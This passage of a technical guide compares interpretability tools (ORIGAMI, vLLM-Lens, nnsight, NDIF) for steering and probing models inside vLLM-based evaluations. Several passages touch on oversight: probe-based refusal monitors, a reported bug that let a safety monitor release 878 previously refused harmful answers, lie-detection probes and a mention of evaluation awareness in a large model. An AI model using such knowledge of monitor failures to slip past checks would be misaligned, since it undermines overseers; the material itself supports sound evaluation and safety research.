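g = 1 if s > θ, otherwise 0
hₗ ← hₗ + g·r, for layers l = 15 to 23

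The first line is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the threshold θ is 0.3. A token in a request for help with a burglary might score 0.45, so it is pushed towards refusal nine times as it passes up through the layers. A token in the sweater story might score 0.05, so it passes through unchanged.

A CUDA graph cannot pause while Python code chooses between these two cases, so ORIGAMI keeps the steering kernels in the graph for every token. The kernel at layer 12 writes g to a fixed place in GPU memory, and the kernels at layers 15 to 23 read it from there, so no data has to travel to the CPU. The compiler rejects any program whose test comes at or after the layer it controls.

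A harness that receives h₁₂ after the call can compute the same s, but too late to steer that token. The researcher could send the request again with steering switched on. This requires a second call, but it works for a test on the prompt alone, because steering at layer 15 and above cannot change what layer 12 computes for the same prompt.

It stops working when the test also covers the answer. Steering at the tenth token affects the eleventh, which then needs its own test. The harness would have to take over the engine's generation loop, requesting one token at a time, reading h₁₂, and repeating the call with steering whenever s exceeds θ. An answer of 200 tokens would take between 200 and 400 requests, each with a list of the positions to steer.

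### FlashInspect

ORIGAMI's FlashInspect kernel replaces FlashAttention when a program needs attention scores. It takes advantage of most methods using only the large scores. These are hard to identify because each score is a share of a total, which is unknown until the kernel has gone through all earlier tokens.

Take three earlier tokens with raw weights of 4, 1 and 15, one per block, and a threshold τ of 0.25. The kernel works with the total so far:

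| Token | Raw weight | Total so far | Share so far | Keep for now? | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.20 |
| patio | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | No | 0.05 |
| pantry | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 |

The total only grows, so a token's share of it can only fall. Once that share is below the threshold, it stays below, so the kernel can safely discard "patio". After the last block, a second kernel computes the final shares and removes "bucket", which leaves "pantry" as the only token with a score above 0.25.

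The shares of one token add up to 1, so no more than 1/τ shares can exceed τ. If τ is 0.01 and the text has 16,000 tokens, a head returns at most 1.6 million scores instead of 256 million. If the space for provisional scores runs out, the kernel marks the result as incomplete, but this never happened in the reported tests. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect reduced throughput by 5.2 per cent, while recomputing the scores reduced it by 19.9 per cent. Studies of weak, widely spread attention would still need the full set of scores.

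### Switching per request, and the cost

Several programs can share one server. ORIGAMI keeps a table with one bit for each request-program pair and updates it before each pass. A kernel checks the bits and changes only the rows of the requests a program applies to, so steered and unsteered samples can run in the same batch. An operator can also turn a program off for everyone in microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM without the program takes 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B.

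Blum and colleagues compared the throughput of nine programs with that of plain vLLM 0.11.1 on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral 8x7B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. They ran the programs one at a time on 250 chat prompts, with 512 tokens of input and 128 of output for each prompt. One program, which steers the choice of experts (subnetworks that process only some tokens), ran only on Mixtral. They tested the tenth program, a sparse autoencoder, separately.

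| What ran | Measure | Change against plain vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Nine programs, one at a time | Throughput | −1.84% (harmonic mean) |
| Six programs together, Llama 3.1 8B | Throughput | −9.7% |
| SAE on one layer | Time between tokens | +2.6% to +9.1% |
| SAE on five layers | Time between tokens | +13.5% to +42.8% |

The paper calls the overhead negligible, which is true of the first row but not the last. SAEs require a lot of computation because they multiply every token's vector by a very large matrix. In a test on a 70B model, they also took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, memory that vLLM could have used to serve more requests at once. ORIGAMI can free this memory while the SAEs are off.

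These tests measure speed. For models without published steering vectors, they used random ones, which take as long to add as real ones but can't show whether steering changes behaviour as intended. Steering was confirmed to work where a real vector was available, such as the one for refusal on Llama.

Much of ORIGAMI's speed advantage comes from the choice of baselines. When steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, ORIGAMI increased the time between tokens by 1.2 per cent, compared with 154 per cent for nnsight and 443 per cent for TransformerLens, which both launch kernels from Python. Blum and colleagues found that EasySteer, a steering framework built on vLLM, adds about as much overhead as ORIGAMI in its fast mode, which places simple steering inside the CUDA graph. That mode does not support probes or conditional steering, and more complex steering splits the graph and reduces throughput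 by up to 39 per cent. ORIGAMI has not been compared directly with vLLM Hook or DMI, and the percentages in the different papers come from tests on different models, GPUs and versions of vLLM.

vLLM can reuse stored results when two requests begin with the same text, a feature called prefix caching. The stored results of a steered prompt include the effect of the steering, and ORIGAMI does not yet support different programs for requests that share a beginning. A controlled experiment that runs the same sweater story with and without steering uses such requests, so the researcher should turn prefix caching off.

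### What an ordinary HTTP request can reach

How much of each tool a harness can use over HTTP depends on what the operator fixes when the server starts.

| Tool | Fixed at the start | Left to each request | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own extraction | Layers | Whether to include generated tokens | A file on the server |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Worker and configuration file | Layers to capture, steering settings | With the output, or on disk |
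| DMI | HookPoints | Nothing; a rule on the server may drop requests | A database |
| ORIGAMI | Programs with their vectors and thresholds | Which programs to leave out | The model's text; small scores on the CPU |

vLLM's own extraction is the easiest to reach. Inspect's extra_body setting can add the field `kv_transfer_params` to a request, with `include_output_tokens` set to true. The scorer then has to find the file, which means access to the server's disk and a way to learn the path. If Inspect does not pass the path on, the request can name the file itself, for instance after the sample's ID. The operator has to allow this first, and vLLM's documentation recommends it only for trusted clients, because such a request can write anywhere on the server.

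For vLLM Hook, Ko and colleagues provide their own client, MiaClient, which connects to a running server. A custom Inspect provider could call MiaClient and put a probe's score or a single vector into the metadata. DMI needs no change to the request, but the scorer has to look up the activations in the database and match them to the sample. Desai and colleagues' system runs as a separate program, so it would need a server built around it before a harness could use it.

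Only ORIGAMI runs the conditional refusal inside vLLM's fast path, and the only change a request can make is to leave it out. To try ten values of θ, the researcher must either load ten versions of the program before starting the server or restart the server for each value.

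## vLLM-Lens, a vLLM plug-in with its own Inspect provider

vLLM-Lens, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute's code repository, lets a researcher choose which layers to read and which vector to add in each Inspect request. The researcher can therefore run the sweater stories at ten steering strengths on one server without restarting it.

The plug-in supports what its developers call top-down interpretability, which uses methods such as probes and steering to find or change information in a model without fully explaining how the model processes it. The developers wanted to use these methods on the largest open models because some behaviours may appear only there. They cite earlier research that found signs of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) in the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

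### Installation

Installing the package registers it with both vLLM and Inspect. vLLM loads it through `general_plugins`, an entry point for outside code. A vLLM guide (2025) recommends plug-ins for small changes because they contain only the code that differs and operators can switch them on or off. The other option is a fork, a modified copy of the whole engine. Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose to fork SGLang, according to its *interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

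vLLM-Lens is not among the seven local providers built into Inspect. It uses Model API Extensions, the mechanism that the UK AI Security Institute offers for adding providers. In an existing evaluation, the researcher only changes the prefix of the model name:

`inspect eval sweater.py --model vllm-lens/meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct`

According to *vLLM-Lens*, the new provider extends Inspect's own vLLM provider and is otherwise used the same way. It should therefore be able to run agents with tools, which the TransformerLens provider cannot do.

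The plug-in still depends on vLLM's internal data structures, which may change between releases. Ko and colleagues note, for example, that IBM's vLLM Hook v1 already requires the second version of vLLM's model runner, the component that prepares and runs each forward pass. Researchers should record the vLLM and plug-in versions and keep them fixed during an experiment.

### The path of a request

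Suppose the sweater probe reads layer 16 and the prompt has 80 tokens. The solver or scorer makes this call:

```
config = GenerateConfig(
    max_tokens=1,
    extra_body={"extra_args": {"output_residual_stream": [16]}},
)
output = await model.generate(state.messages, config=config)
vectors = output.metadata["activations"]["residual_stream"]
```

One new token is enough because the forward pass over the prompt already computes the vectors the probe needs. The request then goes through six steps:

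1. Inspect's provider sends the request to vLLM over HTTP. If it contains a steering vector, the provider first converts the tensor into a form that JSON can carry.
2. On the server, the plug-in reads the extra arguments. It installs PyTorch hooks on the GPU workers, unless an earlier request has already done so, and sends them any steering vectors. vLLM typically runs one worker process per GPU.
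3. During each forward pass, the hooks copy or change only the rows that belong to this request.
4. The plug-in moves the copies to CPU memory and compresses them without loss.
5. When generation ends, the plug-in collects the copies and removes surplus ones. vLLM often computes a few tokens beyond the end of an answer and discards them, so the plug-in discards their activations as well.
6. The reply carries the activations as base64, a text encoding that uses four characters for every three bytes. The provider decodes them and puts them into the metadata of ModelOutput.

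Base64 is much more compact than the Hugging Face provider's nested lists. Without compression, the vectors for 80 tokens and one layer of Llama 3.1 8B take 655 KB in binary form and 874 KB as base64. As a list of decimal numbers, they would take about 4.9 MB.

The documented request format lets users choose layers but not tokens, so a probe that uses only the last token still receives vectors for the whole prompt. This matters little for a short story, but for an agent transcript of 20,000 tokens, one layer takes 164 MB and all 32 layers take 5.2 GB, or about 7 GB as uncompressed base64 in a single reply. vLLM-Lens therefore works best with a few layers at a time. vLLM's own extraction avoids such large replies by writing the vectors to a file.

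The plug-in's documentation does not explain how Inspect logs the decoded activations. Older versions of the Hugging Face provider silently logged tensors as None, so researchers should check the log of one sample before a long run, or save the activations to a separate file.

### Finding one request's rows

Continuous batching puts tokens from many requests into one tensor, so the hooks have to find the right rows. Suppose request A contributes five tokens to a forward pass, B contributes one and C contributes three. vLLM keeps a list of request IDs, `req_ids`, and a list of boundaries:

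query_start_loc = [0, 5, 6, 9]

The request at index i owns the rows from query_start_loc[i] up to, but not including, query_start_loc[i + 1].

| Request | Index | Tokens | Rows | Steered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 to 4 | No |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | No |
| C | 2 | 3 | 6 to 8 | Yes |

If only C asks for steering, the hook finds C at index 2, looks up the boundaries 6 and 9, and computes

x[6:9] ← x[6:9] + αv

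Rows 6 to 8 change, and rows 0 to 5 stay the same. If the researcher requests A's activations in the same pass, the plug-in copies rows 0 to 4. Steered, probed and ordinary samples can share a batch this way, so the researcher needs only one copy of the model.

These row numbers are valid for only one pass. Once A and C have processed their prompts, each adds one token per pass. If B is still running, the boundaries become [0, 1, 2, 3] and C is in row 2. If B has finished and no new request has arrived, they become [0, 1, 2] and C is in row 1. A hook that kept using row 2 would miss C and could steer a new request instead.

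*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm such a mistake can do. Their system runs probes inside vLLM and refuses a request when a probe flags harmful content. They stored each request's probe results under its row in the batch instead of its ID, and stopped clearing them when a new request took over the row. With one policy, which had no check that could detect the error, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and the system released 878 answers to harmful prompts that it had previously refused.

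vLLM-Lens looks up the request IDs along with the boundaries, but the test did not include it. Zhang and colleagues list it among the tools that assign each activation to its request, but they did not test whether it always does so correctly. A researcher can check this by sending the same prompt alone and in a mixed batch, then comparing the activation vectors.

Small differences in this check can occur even when the rows were not mixed up, because with standard GPU kernels the other requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues submitted every prompt twice, 0.8 to 6.3 per cent of the pairs received different decisions, although each decision used the right request's activations. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which removes this effect but runs more slowly, all 5,964 pairs received matching decisions. The check is clearer in this mode, but vLLM does not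 support the mode for every model.

### Long prompts and reused prompts

vLLM can split a long prompt over several forward passes, so its activations arrive in pieces, as Goodfire points out for SGLang. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per pass, a 5,000-token transcript arrives as pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 904 rows. The plug-in has to join them in the right order.

Steering one particular token also becomes harder. Counting tokens and rows from zero, token 4,100 is row 4 of the third piece, which starts at token 4,096. If the request's rows start at row 30 of the batch, the hook has to change row 34.

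Prefix caching could leave gaps in the captured activations, because a hook captures activations only for tokens that vLLM computes in that pass, not for those whose cached results it reuses. In an agent run, a capture on the last call could return vectors for only the newest turn. The vLLM-Lens documentation does not cover whether the plug-in prevents this. Researchers can check for gaps by comparing the number of vectors with the number of tokens, and can turn prefix caching off if any vectors are missing.

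### Steering on every GPU, capture on one

After tensor-parallel GPUs add up their partial results, each holds an identical copy of the residual stream, x, and uses it to compute its part of the next layer.

Suppose there are four GPUs and a hook adds αv on the first one only. If aₖ is the function that GPU k's attention heads compute, the next attention step produces

a₁(x + αv) + a₂(x) + a₃(x) + a₄(x)

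instead of

a₁(x + αv) + a₂(x + αv) + a₃(x + αv) + a₄(x + αv)

If the steering vector were added only on the first GPU, only the heads on that GPU would respond to it, and the four copies of the residual stream would no longer match. vLLM-Lens therefore adds the vector on all four GPUs. The vector still counts only once, because each GPU adds it to its own copy of the complete sum.

Capture changes nothing, so it can run on one GPU. The four copies are identical, so saving all of them would only quadruple the data.

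The plug-in also supports pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different GPUs or machines. If the first machine holds layers 1 to 15 and the second holds layers 16 to 30, the output of layer 16 has to come from the second machine. The developers also list support for data parallelism, which runs several copies of a model, and expert parallelism, which spreads a model's expert subnetworks across GPUs.

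### What a steering request contains

To steer the model, a researcher puts one or more SteeringVector objects into `apply_steering_vectors`. The example in *vLLM-Lens* sets five fields:

- `activations` holds the vector v.
- `layer_indices` lists the layers where the hooks add it.
- `scale` sets the strength, α.
- `position_indices` lists the token positions to change.
- `norm_match` is true or false.

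The documentation gives no formula for `norm_match`, but the name suggests that the plug-in first scales the vector to the length of the activation it changes. Suppose x has length 20, v has length 1 and the scale is 4. The plug-in would then add a vector of length 4 without norm matching and one of length 80 with it. The longer vector could easily make the answer incoherent. Anyone reproducing a published steering experiment has to know whether it used norm matching.

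The same request can name a LoRA adapter, so the server can also apply a small weight edit to one sample and not to others. An activation oracle can use this feature because its weights can be an adapter to the subject model.

### Speed on one GPU

The developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on a single GPU. Each tool used OPT-30B, an open model Meta released in 2022, to generate 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The tools captured the residual stream of one layer at every token.

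| Compared with | Result for vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face transformers | 8.1 times faster |
| nnsight 0.6.3, vLLM version | 10.6 times faster |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times faster |
| Plain vLLM, without capture | About 20 per cent slower |

The developers used each tool's default settings. For tools without automatic batching, they started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the size until the run fit in GPU memory. This search is reasonable but can miss the best batch size. If at most 250 prompts fit in memory, it settles on 128, so a more careful user of TransformerLens or transformers might narrow the gap. The vLLM version of nnsight ran out of CPU memory, so the developers had to calculate its batch size by hand.

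They also acknowledge that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on Isambard, the British computing cluster where they ran the tests, so the results may favour their tool. But they expect a larger advantage in real audits, where some samples need steering, others need probes and others need neither, though they did not measure such a mixture.

The comparison with nnsight may soon be out of date. In a provisional test, a development version of nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four GPUs with tensor parallelism. The developers attribute most of the original gap to faults that this version fixes.

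Blum and colleagues did not test vLLM-Lens, but they also found TransformerLens slower than nnsight in their steering test. The slowdowns they measured against plain vLLM were much smaller than those implied by the vLLM-Lens benchmark, which are about 13-fold for nnsight's vLLM version and more than 50-fold for TransformerLens. They measured the time between tokens, not how many requests a tool can process at once, which matters a great deal for a job of 1,000 completions. The figure of 44.8 therefore applies to large batches and would probably be lower for a single conversation.

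The 20 per cent overhead compared with plain vLLM may not hold for small models. vLLM-Lens uses PyTorch hooks, and Python code does not run when vLLM replays a CUDA graph. Zhang and colleagues tried a Python hook with vLLM in eager mode on Qwen3-4B, which is about one-eighth the size of OPT-30B, and got only 35 to 49 per cent of vLLM's normal throughput. Their setup also had to turn off other optimisations, which by itself reduced throughput by 15 to 19 per cent. Eager mode slows small models more because their GPU work per token is shorter, so launching kernels takes up a larger share of the time.

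Capture can add much less overhead than this. Zhang and colleagues kept at least 96 per cent of the throughput when they built capture into the CUDA graph and evaluated the probes on the GPU. However, their system returns decisions about requests, not activations that researchers can analyse.

### Speed on several machines

The developers timed an evaluation of three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples, using machines with four 80 GB H100 GPUs each. A trillion-parameter model does not fit on one of these machines, because it takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter and the four GPUs hold only 320 GB in total.

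| Model | Parameters | Machines | GPUs used | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5, 8-bit | 745 billion | 5 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 | 4:26 |

The run on Kimi-K2.5 took about 0.7 seconds per sample, fast enough to repeat an evaluation many times a day. It used 71 GPU-minutes, compared with 4 for Gemma, so access to hardware remains the main obstacle.

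The table shows that capture works across machines, but not how much it slows these models down, because it has no column for plain vLLM. It also has no column for a rival tool. The developers tried to include nnsight's vLLM version, but it ran out of memory on several machines with more than about 100 samples, even with small models. The times do not rise steadily with model size. GLM 5 took longer than the larger Kimi-K2.5, but the models differ in design, number format and GPU count, so the cause is unclear.

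### What the plug-in cannot reach

vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream. The ten methods that Blum and colleagues chose to represent the literature show how much this excludes. Truthful Intervention changes values inside attention, Universal Prefixes reads attention scores, and SteerMoE changes which experts a model uses. SEAL and Conditional Refusal steer only when a condition holds, such as the appearance of a certain token or a high probe score. None of these five methods fits the plug-in's documented options.

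vLLM Hook v1 covers part of this gap through its capture of queries and keys, but it has no documented Inspect provider. For a residual-stream probe in an existing Inspect evaluation, vLLM-Lens is the simpler choice. For attention-based detection of prompt injection, vLLM Hook is the better starting point, even though someone has to write the connection to Inspect.

Making a decision within the same forward pass would need new code in vLLM-Lens, but Inspect can still act between calls. An agent's solver could run a probe on the reply and decide whether to carry out the tool call it contains. This would stop a harmful command but not change the text that led to it. Zhang and colleagues observe that vLLM-Lens leaves the operator to decide whether to hold the output for such a check.

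The plug-in has no option for gradients either, so the gradient of "pantry" minus "bucket" still requires a replay in another library.

The user has to edit the plug-in's source to read or change anything else, such as the output of a single attention head. The plug-in's developers consider this manageable for coding agents. The edited hook has to follow the same rules about rows and GPUs. For example, capturing from the first GPU alone would miss most heads.

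The developers have announced a more flexible interface in the style of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for running a researcher's own functions inside models on remote servers. The documentation for version 1.1.0, current in May 2026, does not include it. There, the developers still tell users to edit the source for additional hooks and recommend nnsight or TransformerLens to those who need more flexibility.

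## nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

With nnsight, the researcher writes the analysis first and the library runs it inside the forward pass, returning only the values the researcher marks for saving. vLLM-Lens instead returns the tensors the researcher requests, to be analysed after the call. Models used with nnsight can run on the researcher's own GPU or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that Northeastern University developed with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes both the library and the service. Inspect's nnterp provider builds on nnsight but uses it only to return hidden states.

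### One trace, line by line

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to find out where a model holds a piece of information. In this example, two 80-token versions of the sweater story both end with "Noah will look for the sweater in the". In the first, Noah watches Hannah move the sweater, so the next word should be "pantry". In the second, he leaves before she moves it, so the next word should be "bucket". The code below copies one vector from the first story's run into the second's. It follows the syntax on the NNsight project page for version 0.8.4, dated 23 November 2026.

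```
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with model.trace([saw, left], remote=True):
    layer = model.model.layers[15]
    layer.output[1, -1] = layer.output[0, -1]
    z = model.output.logits[1, -1]
    m = (z[pantry] - z[bucket]).save()
```

Here `saw` and `left` are the two stories, and `pantry` and `bucket` are the numbers of those tokens in the vocabulary. When Python reaches the `with` line, no forward pass has started. nnsight holds back the indented code and, because of `remote=True`, sends it to NDIF together with the stories. The model then runs there:

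1. The first 16 layers process both stories as usual. nnsight counts layers from 0, so `layers[15]` is the sixteenth.
2. The output of layer 16 is now a tensor of 2 × 80 × 4,096 numbers. The code overwrites the last token's vector in the second story with the one from the first.
3. The other 16 layers continue from the changed tensor.
4. The model computes its scores for the next token, and the code subtracts the score of "bucket" from the score of "pantry".
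5. The server returns `m`, the only value marked with `.save()`.

If `m` is much higher with the patch than without it, the copied vector carries information about whether Noah saw the move. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the model completes "The Louvre is located in the city of". Copying the vector for "Colosseum" from a matching sentence changes the answer from Paris to Rome.

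Without `remote=True`, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine, so they can test an experiment on a small model first. nnsight can also do a trial run with fake tensors that have a shape but no contents. This catches a wrong index before the job joins a queue.

### What crosses the network

The amount of data returned depends on where the researcher puts `.save()`. A full patching study of this story would repeat the patch for every combination of the 32 layers and 80 tokens, or 2,560 runs. The table assumes 2 bytes per number.

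| Value saved | Numbers | One run | 2,560 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every token of both stories | 20.5 million | 41 MB | 105 GB |
| One layer's output for both stories | 655,360 | 1.3 MB | 3.4 GB |
| One layer's vector for one token | 4,096 | 8 KB | 21 MB |
| "pantry" minus "bucket" | 1 | 2 bytes | 5 KB |

At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the paper's tests, the first row would take about half an hour to download. The last row would take no noticeable time, although each request also carries the code, the prompts and some administrative data.

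The waiting time per request then matters more than the data. In the paper's test with Llama 3.1 8B, a remote run took about 0.7 seconds longer than a local one, which adds up to almost half an hour over 2,560 separate requests. A session avoids this by sending many traces as one request, and later traces can use values from earlier ones. Sessions can also train a probe on the server. The paper includes sample code that does this for Llama 3.1 405B, but the code is written for 4,096 numbers per token and that model uses 16,384.

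A single patch does not require sending code. With vLLM-Lens, a researcher could fetch layer 16's vectors for both stories, subtract one last-token vector from the other, and send the difference as a steering vector for that token. Adding it at strength 1 gives the same patch apart from rounding. The transfer is only about 1.3 MB. Sending code is worthwhile in large studies and in experiments where something has to happen during the pass.

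### Decisions and gradients

One such experiment runs a probe at layer 12 and steers at layer 20 only if the result exceeds 0.9. In a trace, this takes an ordinary `if`:

```
with model.trace(story, remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[11].output[0, -1]
    if torch.sigmoid(h @ w + b) > 0.9:
        model.model.layers[19].output[0, -1] += alpha * v
    z = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()
```

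The researcher sends the probe's weights w and b and the steering vector v with the code. Trying ten thresholds takes ten requests or one session, whereas ORIGAMI would need ten programs or ten restarts.

nnsight also gives access to gradients, which none of the vLLM tools in the previous two sections return. This allows attribution patching, a fast approximation of the 2,560-run study. Let x be the vector for one token at one layer. The effect of patching it is roughly

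Δm ≈ ∇ₓm · (x_saw − x_left)

where ∇ₓm is the gradient of "pantry" minus "bucket". One forward pass over each story and one backward pass give an estimate for every layer and token. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide nnsight code that collects the activations and gradients for this method. The formula treats the model as if it responded in a straight line, so a large patch can have a very different effect from the estimate, and researchers normally confirm the biggest effects with real patches.

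Weight edits are more restricted on a shared server. According to the paper, users work with a copy of the parameters and cannot change the originals. To stop the model from writing along a direction v, a researcher can instead have the trace multiply the output of every component that writes to the residual stream by (I − vvᵀ). This has the same effect as replacing each matrix W with (I − vvᵀ)W, but it lasts for one request and does not affect other users.

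### The intervention graph and later versions

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the code in the block never ran as ordinary Python on the server. nnsight turned it into what they call an intervention graph. They treat the model as a graph C = (V, A, E), in which V contains values such as a layer's output, A contains operations such as a layer, and the edges E connect them. An experiment is a second, smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′) with two kinds of connection to the first:

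getters ⊆ V × A′
setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes a result back into the model. In the patching example, one getter reads layer 16's output, the experiment's operations copy the vector, and one setter feeds the changed tensor to layer 17. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 12 in the same pass.

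While Python ran the block, every value was a placeholder. Multiplying a placeholder by 2 added a multiplication to the graph. The wrappers covered 217 PyTorch operations. nnsight then wrote the graph as JSON and sent it to the server, which deleted each intermediate value after the last operation that used it, unless the user had called `.save()` on that value. Because the graph was JSON, a harness could store the exact experiment as data in its log.

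Current versions appear to have dropped the recorded graph. According to the NNsight page, reading an output gives "the real tensor" once the model reaches that module. NDIF's *Releases* (2026), nnsight's version history, mentions a setting in version 0.5.13 that caches a trace's source code. Both suggest that nnsight now takes the Python text of the block and runs it in step with the model. The `if` in the probe example depends on this, since Python cannot branch on a placeholder that has no value yet.

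The change also affects how researchers write experiments. A graph can match each operation to its layer, but running code has to request layers in the order the model computes them. If code reads layer 20 and then layer 5, layer 5 will have finished before the code requests it. During generation, a loop over tokens needs a fixed upper limit, or the code after the loop may not run. Older tutorials and tools can mislead on these points. For example, the guide for lmprobe, a probe-training library, still describes remote results as placeholders.

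Security is the more serious issue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted NDIF with Anthropic's Garcon, in which hooks run arbitrary code. They considered it unsafe for Garcon users to share a model, so each needs a separate copy. A graph of known tensor operations limits what a user can do to the server, but Python source does not. If NDIF now runs Python source, it has to contain each user's code in some other way, such as a separate process without access to files or the network. NDIF's public pages on access and sign-up do not describe these protections. A laboratory that runs its own server should check the code for them before it admits users it does not trust.

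### How NDIF shares a model

The main reason to share a large model is the resources needed to load it. In the paper's design, NDIF keeps each model in GPU memory, and a web server queues incoming experiments. When an experiment's turn comes, every GPU that holds part of the model receives the whole experiment. If the code uses a tensor split across several GPUs, NDIF joins the pieces, runs the code on the complete tensor, and splits the result again. A researcher who wants all the attention heads therefore does not have to know which GPU computes which head. When the job is done, the server notifies the researcher's program, which downloads the saved values.

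The server ran experiments one at a time, so users shared the loaded weights but not the forward pass. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 users, each requesting one layer's output for a prompt of at most 24 words. The median response time grew about linearly with the number of users. The researchers planned to combine several users' experiments in one batch later. NDIF's *The Fabric* now describes users sharing preloaded models simultaneously but gives no newer measurements. An evaluation that sends thousands of long transcripts would put far more load on the queue than the simulated users did.

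### Who may use it, and which models it runs

Anyone can install nnsight and use it on their own hardware, but access to NDIF's computers is restricted. *Remote Execution*, lmprobe's guide, says that users must be based in the United States. *The Fabric*, NDIF's own account, says that the computers are for educational and research users "with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator", after they create an account through CILogin, a login service for universities. NDIF's own statement is the better guide, and under it a researcher in Europe with an American co-author should qualify. Researchers abroad should still confirm access before planning a study around it.

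The service is free. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models and links to a status page for the full list. A newer home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, shows Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and an image generator. On that page, NDIF also offers to load other models on request, including checkpoints saved during training. The hosted models can therefore change between two runs of the same evaluation. nnsight has functions that check whether a model is running, which a harness could call before starting the first sample.

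None of these pages lists a quota for requests, computing time or downloads. A researcher planning a run of several thousand samples should ask NDIF first, since unpublished limits may apply.

A laboratory can avoid these conditions by running the service itself. The server code is public, and NDIF documents how to build and start its containers. Since version 0.5.14, nnsight lets users set the server's full web address, so they can send the same trace to a private machine. Running the service privately also suits evaluations whose prompts must not leave the laboratory.

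Neither route gives access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design, letting outsiders run experiments while the weights stay on the company's machines. That would come close to the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. The company would have to restrict what users can save, because code that can read a weight matrix could otherwise return it to the user.

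### Measurements from the paper

The paper's speed tests are now about two years old, but they show where a remote service saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts. On local hardware, the choice of library made almost no difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, nnsight, TransformerLens and two similar libraries all took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. The much larger gaps in the vLLM-Lens benchmark are mostly due to batching.

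| Llama 3.1 70B | Loading the model | Patching one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | 43.6 s | 1.99 s |
| NDIF | 0.7 s | 2.37 s |

NDIF saves 43 seconds at the start and then loses about 0.4 seconds per batch, so a researcher running the model locally on suitable GPUs would catch up after about 114 batches. The paper states that remote execution improves runtime for models of 3 billion parameters or more, but its detailed results support this only if runtime includes loading. Patching alone took longer on NDIF at all eight model sizes tested, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. For a long evaluation, NDIF is therefore useful because it provides GPUs the researcher doesn't have, not because it is faster.

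The paper that introduced NDIF also compared it with Petals, a service in which volunteers' computers each run a few layers of a model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send the hidden states to the researcher's computer in the middle of the forward pass and wait for the changed version.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers to show that researchers needed such a service, noting the largest open model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 per cent. In 2019–2020, the median released model was 2.7 times the size of the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times the size. The evidence is limited because all the papers come from the reference list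 of one survey, and the team estimated some older models' MMLU scores from their size. The analysis also does not distinguish researchers who lacked hardware from those who preferred a small model because it is easier to understand. It covers the field up to 2024, before tools such as vLLM-Lens made trillion-parameter models practical for groups with enough GPUs.

### nnsight on vLLM

nnsight can also run its traces inside vLLM on the researcher's own hardware. Version 0.5.13, released on 19 December 2025, rewrote this connection and added tensor parallelism. The example in its release notes splits Llama 3.1 8B over two GPUs and generates 30 tokens. At every step, the trace copies one MLP output to CPU memory and records the scores and the chosen token. Because the researcher writes the code, a trace is not limited to the residual stream as vLLM-Lens is.

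That version requires vLLM 0.12 or later. Version 0.5.14, released in January 2026, made vLLM optional to install and fixed Triton, a compiler for GPU code, at version 3.5.0 to keep the combination stable. The vLLM requirement is only a minimum, so a newer release may still break a trace.

Moving an experiment from transformers to vLLM requires changing more than the model class. The final scores are at `model.output.logits` in the transformers version, while the vLLM examples use `model.logits.output`. Tensor shapes also differ, because vLLM's stacked tensors have no separate dimension for each prompt. Gradients are unavailable on vLLM, and attention scores are unavailable while FlashAttention is on.

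nnsight 0.6.3 was slow and ran out of memory in the *vLLM-Lens* tests, so anyone planning a large run should first measure the current release's speed and memory use on a few hundred samples.

### What a harness provider for NDIF would need

lmprobe shows how little code a connection to NDIF can take. Its users set `backend="nnsight"` and `remote=True`, and the library fetches activations from NDIF and keeps them in a local cache, so a second analysis of the same prompts needs no further requests. But lmprobe only has to read activations for finished prompts, and its guide warns that nobody has fully tested the remote functions. An Inspect provider would also have to generate answers and support agents.

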